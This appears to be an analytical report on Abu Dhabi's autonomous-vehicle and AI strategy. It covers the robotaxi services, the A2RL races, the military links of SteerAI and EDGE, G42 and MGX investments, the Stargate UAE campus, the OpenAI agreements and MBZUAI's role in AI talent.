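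War disrupted robotaxi services in the first half of 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, WeRide suspended its Dubai fleet but kept operating in Abu Dhabi, according to Daily Dispatch's *WeRide suspends robotaxi fleet in Dubai as Iran conflict widens* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Top Three Robotaxi Firms Suspend Some Services in Middle East* reports that Apollo Go stopped testing across the UAE but continued its commercial service in Abu Dhabi. The fighting probably also reduced demand, so the 31,075 trips may understate what the service could do in a normal half-year.

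In a release on Zawya, Abu Dhabi Mobility says the vehicles achieved a "99.9% safety rate" in 2025. It is not clear what this is a percentage of. If it means that one trip in a thousand involved an incident, then at that rate there would have been about 31 incidents in the first half of 2026, and they could have been anything from a hard stop to a collision. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the number of crashes, their severity and the distance driven.

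### Goods, ports and air taxis

Other driverless vehicles are at earlier stages, and some of the announcements describe pilots or products still in development.

| | Latest known status | Technology supplier |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide robotaxis | Open to the public, driverless since November 2025 | WeRide (China) |
| AutoGo robotaxis | Open to the public, driverless since January 2026 | Baidu (China) |
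| Delivery vehicles | Pilot; Neolix suspended its operations in March 2026 | Neolix (China) |
| Trucks at a Khalifa Port terminal | Six announced in 2021, after a two-month trial | Westwell (China) |
| Trucks in Khalifa Economic Zones | Supervised pilot, February 2026 | Autotech |
| Water taxis | In development in late 2025 | TII (Abu Dhabi) |
| Air taxis | Makers' forecast in 2024 of a launch in 2025 | Archer and Joby (US) |

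The delivery vehicles run on city streets without a driver, under what the UAE government's *Autonomous delivery vehicles in Abu Dhabi* describes as a pilot programme. Reuters' *China’s Neolix halts autonomous delivery operations in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Neolix suspended its deliveries during the war. It is unclear whether they have resumed.

In 2021, the CSP Abu Dhabi terminal at Khalifa Port said its six electric trucks would help load and unload ships and would be the first of their kind in the Middle East (AD Ports Group, 2021). Almost five years later, Abu Dhabi Mobility launched a pilot of autonomous trucks on dedicated routes in the nearby industrial zone, also a first for the region (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi launches pilot operation of autonomous trucks*, 2026).

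The air taxis are the least relevant to autonomy, because Archer and Joby designed their first aircraft to carry a pilot.

In 2025 SASC reviewed the first phase of trials on land, at sea and in the air. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) reported "significant progress in performance efficiency and safety" but gave no figures. Sheikh Hamdan also told government bodies to simplify and unify their requirements for trials, which suggests that companies still faced different rules from different agencies a year after SASC's creation.

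### Have the races helped?

ASPIRE's chief executive, Stephane Timpano, told Ibrahim (2025), in *Abu Dhabi on the fast track to autonomous mobility*, that A2RL compresses "years of R&D into minutes of competition" and that its findings feed directly into Abu Dhabi's plans for smart transport. In his view, the algorithms that let cars overtake safely at 300 km/h can also improve fleet management, traffic flow and city planning.

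The first claim is plausible for some problems, because racing produces emergencies quickly. The claim about algorithms is much harder to accept, because overtaking software plans the next few seconds for one car, while fleet management assigns many vehicles to passengers or loads over hours. Timpano did not name a product that uses racing software for either purpose.

The robotaxis do not support his case. WeRide and Baidu developed their systems in China, and Uber provides the booking platform. WeRide's local partners pay for the vehicles and run them, while WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support.

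K2 owns AutoGo and is also a partner in Kinetiz, the team that won at Imola. Two Chinese autonomous driving companies, Momenta and the delivery vehicle maker Neolix, sponsor the team, according to NTU Singapore. But AutoGo's taxis use Baidu's software, while Kinetiz's software came largely from NTU and Alp Autonomy. K2's staff may well learn something from racing that helps them run taxis, though nobody has documented an example.

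Racing technology is more likely to reach public vehicles through TII. Its robotics centre has 240 staff in five teams, one each for racing, ground vehicles, boats, aircraft and humanoid robots, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League pushes AI boundaries before real-world use*. Because the teams share a centre, engineers can easily exchange code and advice. The ground team works on trucks that move containers at Abu Dhabi's ports. Enrico Natalizio, the centre's chief researcher, said that racing techniques could inform logistics and everyday transport, and that rare failures on the track help to make other systems safer. But he did not identify anything in the trucks that came from the race cars.

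SteerAI is the strongest candidate. VentureOne, ATRC's commercial arm, launched it in November 2024 to sell technology developed at TII. SteerAI supplies A2RL with a kit of sensors and software for navigation, perception and working out the car's position, on which teams can build their racing software. In a press release on Zawya, Timpano called the kit the car's "backbone". Testing the kit at racing speed could expose faults that SteerAI would then fix in its other products.

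So far, though, the documented transfer has been from TII's laboratory to the racetrack. SteerAI has not identified any change to its industrial products that resulted from a race. In October 2025 the company was running pilots in industry and defence, and its acting chief executive, in an interview with Ibrahim, spoke of robotaxis as something for later.

I expect any benefit from racing to be in components more than in driving decisions. Sensors and computers that survive a race should cope with heat and vibration on a truck, and software that can locate a car when satellite signals fail is useful in a port or a tunnel.

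 Driving decisions are less likely to carry over, because streets have the pedestrians, mixed traffic and traffic law that a closed track lacks.

The crash at Imola, where one car was close behind another that failed, shows how racing differs from driving on public roads. Traffic law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop, and a robotaxi that does so can avoid most such crashes. A racing car has to follow more closely than that to overtake.

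Races might also make the public more willing to use driverless vehicles. Abu Dhabi Mobility attributed part of the growth in robotaxi trips in 2025 to rising user confidence, but people could have gained that confidence from the taxis themselves. A race in which three of five cars fail to finish could make people less willing to use driverless vehicles.

There is no documented case of software, an engineer or a safety rule moving from A2RL to a public driverless vehicle service. ATRC describes MBZIRC, the older robotics competition, as a contribution to maritime safety but does not name a resulting product. Informal transfer would leave little public record, so the races may still have contributed something.

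### The military connection

Al Bannai runs ATRC, sits on SASC and chairs the defence group EDGE, whose products include drones, missiles and electronic warfare equipment. These posts put him in a good position to move people and technology between the races, civilian transport and defence, but they are not evidence that he has done so.

SteerAI provides firmer evidence of a link. Its first intended customers were in logistics and defence, according to Emirates 24/7's *ATRC Entity Unveils SteerAI*. At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, SteerAI agreed to fit its CoreX autonomy kit to 20 THeMIS ground robots for the UAE's land forces, Unmanned Systems Technology (2025) reported. The robots' maker is Milrem Robotics, an Estonian company in which EDGE bought a majority stake in 2023.

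CoreX uses cameras, lidar and AI software to let a vehicle cross difficult ground by itself and send information to remote operators. Milrem planned to combine the robots with robotic combat vehicles, drones and crewed vehicles in a single combat system. The announcement does not specify whether the 20 robots would carry weapons.

A supplier to A2RL is thus also a military supplier, and its racing and military kit both draw on TII's work, but this does not mean that the army's robots use racing software. SteerAI signed the army deal only about three months after its launch, which left little time for lessons from the track to shape the product. The teams' own racing code is separate, and nothing published connects it to the military programme.

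In January 2026, EDGE joined TII, SteerAI and the robot maker Micropolis in an agreement to test driverless vehicles that move goods within and between factories, according to EDR Magazine's *EDGE, TII, Micropolis, and SteerAI to deploy advanced autonomous logistics platform* (2026). EDGE, a defence company, is the lead partner in this logistics project. Natalizio has also said that the methods his centre is developing to coordinate groups of robots for disaster response have uses in air defence.

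Christou reported that Al Olama called for a united global strategy in his October 2026 appeal to the major powers over AI in weapons. The UAE could set limits for its own forces without waiting for such an agreement, but the president and the military leadership would probably make that decision rather than the AI minister.

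## Money, computing power and AI talent

Abu Dhabi's AI money goes mainly into data centres, which G42 builds, and shares in American technology companies, which MGX buys. ASPIRE handles neither. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs G42, MGX and the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council.

### G42, MGX and the council

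G42 was founded in 2018. Its subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centres, and another, Inception42, sells AI products to companies and government departments. Sheikh Tahnoon controls the group, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Other shareholders include Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investment company, and Microsoft, which invested US$1.5 billion in 2024.

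Mubadala and G42 set up MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI companies, data centres and chips. MGX was an early funder of Stargate, the American data centre venture led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. It has also bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and 15% of the company that took over TikTok's US business. In July 2026 a group that includes MGX and the asset manager BlackRock completed its purchase of Aligned, an American data centre operator. The deal valued Aligned at US$40 billion including debt, and the buyers committed another US$5 billion, according to Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*.

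That same month MGX raised US$49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever, according to Bloomberg's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), which the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah carried. Both figures probably include a good deal of other investors' money and so overstate Abu Dhabi's own stake.

Peng Xiao and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executives of G42 and Mubadala, were among the council's founding members. So people who set the emirate's AI policy also run companies that carry it out and profit from it. This can make decisions quick, but nobody independent is in a position to object to them.

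Faisal Al Bannai's seat on the council is the only visible link between ASPIRE and the two companies. No published contract, grant or shareholding appears to connect ASPIRE with G42 or MGX. The seat lets Al Bannai hear about G42's plans and propose joint work, but it connects officials rather than programmes.

### The Stargate campus

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus, with G42 leading a group of American partners (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Developers measure a data centre by the electrical power it can use, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

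The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will cost about US$30 billion. Khazna is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are a few months late. Al Mubarak promised them for the third quarter of 2026 in a speech covered in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Bloomberg reported that by September 2026 Khazna was aiming for the fourth quarter. They had still not opened in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. A one-quarter delay is small for a project of this size, particularly in a year of war.

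The UAE's working data centres have a combined capacity of 476 megawatts, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). The first phase equals about 40% of that total, and the full campus is more than ten times the total.

The other four gigawatts are much less certain. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A year later the government was still redrawing the plan for that part of the campus. The five gigawatts that some people cite as the UAE's computing power is a goal, and 96% of it lies beyond the phase now nearing completion.

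### American chips and their conditions

The campus depends on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which need a US export licence. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in exchange for access to the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

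In 2026 the Trump administration relaxed the rules further. According to Bloomberg, certain companies, including G42, can now buy advanced chips without asking Washington for approval each time. This removes a serious source of delay, but the dependence on the United States remains, because a later administration could tighten the rules again and G42 could not easily replace Nvidia's hardware.

### What the war changed

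Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site. Iran has attacked the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The UAE is revising the campus plan, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said the later phases would probably be spread around the country instead of filling one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are considering underground halls, and perhaps mountain sites for military and other sensitive data. Three of the sources said the new design includes missile and drone interceptors.

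G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. This is consistent with the sources' expectation that the first phase would go ahead with some extra protection. Neither G42 nor the sources gave a new budget or timetable. But dispersed and fortified data centres would almost certainly cost more than a single campus on flat desert, and cheap land and power were much of the UAE's original appeal.

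The war's effect on investment is mixed. MGX raised its US$49 billion five months into the war, and Khazna said it had seen no drop in customer demand or confidence. But an adviser to data centre operators in the region told Bloomberg that some foreign investors were carrying on much as before while others were waiting. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, thought Gulf funds could pay for buildings and electricity but needed long-term commitments from Western cloud companies to fill the buildings. Failing to get those commitments seems the more important risk. MGX's fundraising mostly reflects confidence in AI, and much of what MGX buys is in America, far from the war.

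It is too early to measure the effect on hiring. The best-known figures on the migration of AI workers lag by about a year, so those for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

### The OpenAI agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 Sheikh Khaled, the crown prince, met OpenAI's Sam Altman and watched Abu Dhabi organisations sign four agreements with the company. Al Bayan carried the official account:

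- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's GPT models across its operations, with help from Inception42.
- The Abu Dhabi government will convert a set of its rules into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials with routine compliance checks.
- Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments and look for opportunities and risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting AI in government, business and education.

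The government project is the furthest along. A pilot already covers food imports, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Officials still make the final decisions. OpenAI still controls the models for this project and ADNOC's, but they run on computers inside the UAE, which addresses a common worry that using foreign AI will send sensitive data out of the country.

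TII develops a family of language models called Falcon, but Abu Dhabi is also buying AI. The official account makes this clear without giving any prices. Abu Dhabi has become a large customer of OpenAI, which it partly owns. MGX already holds shares in the company, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further financing round of US$20–30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

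### How small ASPIRE is by comparison

| | Amount (US$) |
|---|---|
| ASPIRE's four visiting professorships | 2.7 million |
| MBZIRC maritime prizes | Over 3 million |
| A2RL prizes, cars and drones, 2024–2026 | 6.1 million |
| XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion | 15 million |
| ASPIRE's three research institutes, over five years | 54 million |
| Stargate UAE, first gigawatt | 30 billion |
| Aligned, value at purchase | 40 billion |
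| MGX's 2026 fund | 49 billion |

ASPIRE's items total at most about US$81 million, assuming it paid the whole XPRIZE purse. Stargate UAE costs roughly US$30 million per megawatt, so that total would buy less than three megawatts of data centre capacity, and all the A2RL prizes together would buy a fifth of a megawatt.

Besides prizes, ASPIRE has to pay for cars, staff and circuits for its races, and it hasn't published a budget for them. Even if A2RL had cost twenty times its prize money, ASPIRE's total would be under 1% of the cost of Stargate UAE.

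The two kinds of spending also differ in purpose. A data centre earns rent and MGX can sell its shares, while ASPIRE does not get its prize money back. A small programme may still be good value, as research often is. Measured by spending, though, the races are a minor part of Abu Dhabi's AI effort, however much of the publicity they attract.

### From "key thinkers" to a university

The federal strategy's plans for talent were fairly modest. The UAE Government aimed to give AI training to a third of the country's science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) graduates, or 2,000 students, every year. A "Key Thinkers" programme would bring in leading researchers to give lectures and workshops, and offer them incentives to run projects with local partners. A National Virtual AI Institute would connect experts who already worked elsewhere.

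The strategy acknowledged that the country needed visitors because it had no strong academic tradition to supply top researchers. Full-time researchers made up 0.19% of the population, compared with 0.66% in Singapore. One of the strategy's models was Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which it praised for coordinating research without the expense of a new university.

Abu Dhabi then founded a new university anyway. It announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in October 2019 and admitted the first students, all postgraduates, in early 2021. The first undergraduates started in 2025. Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala and sits on the AI council, chairs the university's board of trustees. Its president is Eric Xing, a machine learning researcher from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

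MBZUAI had several hundred students and about 100 faculty members in 2025, and around 100 students graduated that year. This is respectable for a specialist graduate school, but it is a twentieth of the strategy's target of 2,000 students a year. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a short course for an engineering graduate is much easier to provide than a doctorate. MBZUAI may do more for research than the original plan would have, but it can't replace mass training. It is unclear whether the government ever met its target.

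MBZUAI has said that around 80% of its graduates stay in the UAE, which is a good result for a university whose students come mainly from abroad. However, its first class graduated only in 2023, so it is too soon to know how many will still be there after ten years.

MBZUAI often cites its place among the world's top ten for AI in CSRankings, a table based on papers at selective computer science conferences. CSRankings credits a professor's whole publication record to their current employer, so a new university can climb quickly by hiring established people, as MBZUAI did. The ranking is good evidence that the university recruited strong researchers, but weaker evidence of how much they have produced in Abu Dhabi.

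MBZUAI also has a diplomatic use. In 2025 it gave its first honorary doctorate to Altman, according to *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025), on the president's official website.

### ASPIRE's part in research

ASPIRE's research grants have little to do with AI. In 2022 it agreed to fund three institutes, two at UAE University and one at Khalifa University, that work on food security, precision medicine and sustainable energy (Khalifa University, *Two UAE Universities to Set Up Precision Medicine and Food Security Research*, 2022). The funding averages about US$11 million a year for all three over five years. ASPIRE also runs an annual competition for individual projects, the ASPIRE Awards for Research Excellence.

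The visiting professorships are closer to the strategy's "Key Thinkers" idea. In 2022 ASPIRE gave AED 10 million to four researchers from universities in Canada, Denmark, Spain and France, according to Zawya. Jalel Ben Othman of Paris-Saclay University went to Zayed University to work on traffic management, including connected and autonomous vehicles. The others specialised in energy systems for transport, power electronics and satellite remote sensing.

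Only one of the four appointments bore directly on autonomous systems, which is reasonable given that ASPIRE's job covers all of Abu Dhabi's research priorities. ASPIRE therefore contributes to AI talent mostly through the competitions, which bring foreign teams to the emirate for a few weeks.

### What the national rankings measure

The UAE does very well in international comparisons of AI, but they measure different things.

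Microsoft estimates that 64% of working-age people in the UAE used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world, ahead of Singapore at 61% and the United States at 28%. It bases its estimates on the use of its own products, adjusted for people who use other companies' devices and services. The figure covers anyone who used a chatbot, so it reflects a young, well-connected workforce more than an ability to build AI. Microsoft owns part of G42, but it uses the same method for every country.

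According to LinkedIn data in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, the UAE had a net gain of about four AI workers for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024. Only Luxembourg and Cyprus had higher net gains. This is the closest published test of Abu Dhabi's claim to attract talent, and the result supports the claim. However, the figure covers the whole UAE and counts an engineer who applies existing models the same as a leading researcher.

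Stanford also combines dozens of indicators, such as papers, investment and infrastructure, into an overall ranking of national AI strength. The UAE came fifth for 2023 and eighth a year later. The scores just below the top three are so close that a fall of three places means little. The leaders are much further ahead, with the United States scoring nearly five times as high as the UAE. By this measure the UAE is a strong second-tier country, which is impressive for its size but well short of the strategy's goal.

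### Criticisms and replies

Critics of G42 worry about surveillance, partly because the man who controls it is also the UAE's national security adviser. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app with corporate links to G42, was a spying tool for the UAE government. A founder of ToTok denied this, and the telecoms regulator said that UAE law prohibited unlawful interception. The denial is hard to verify, because no independent body in the UAE could have investigated and published its findings. Foreign customers of the new data centres will face the same problem, and will have to rely on encryption, contracts and American oversight.

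The UAE also limits what people can say. A 2021 law makes it a crime to spread false news or rumours online, and Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer and human rights campaigner, has been in prison since 2017 over his posts. The authorities said he had spread false information that harmed national unity. These limits do not affect most machine learning research, but they make Abu Dhabi a poor place to study how governments use AI, because that work could easily conflict with them.

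Relying on foreign staff is a weakness the government has chosen to accept. Citizens are a small minority of the population, so training them could not have filled the laboratories quickly. The country offers long-term "golden" visas to persuade skilled people to stay. Singapore built much of its research base in a similar way. The war is the first serious test of this policy, because foreign researchers can leave more easily than citizens.

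China is the most awkward issue for autonomous systems. American politicians objected for years to G42's dealings with Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its data centres and sold its investments in China, which satisfied the US government enough to approve the chips. But China remains the UAE's largest trading partner, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* points out.

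Abu Dhabi's robotaxis, however, run on Chinese software. Published accounts of the chip agreement do not define the "AI ties" that the UAE promised to cut, so it is unclear whether driving software counts. Washington has not publicly objected to the taxis. If it did, Abu Dhabi might have to choose between the supplier of its chips and the suppliers of its driverless cars. It would probably choose the chip supplier, because there is much more money in the data centres.
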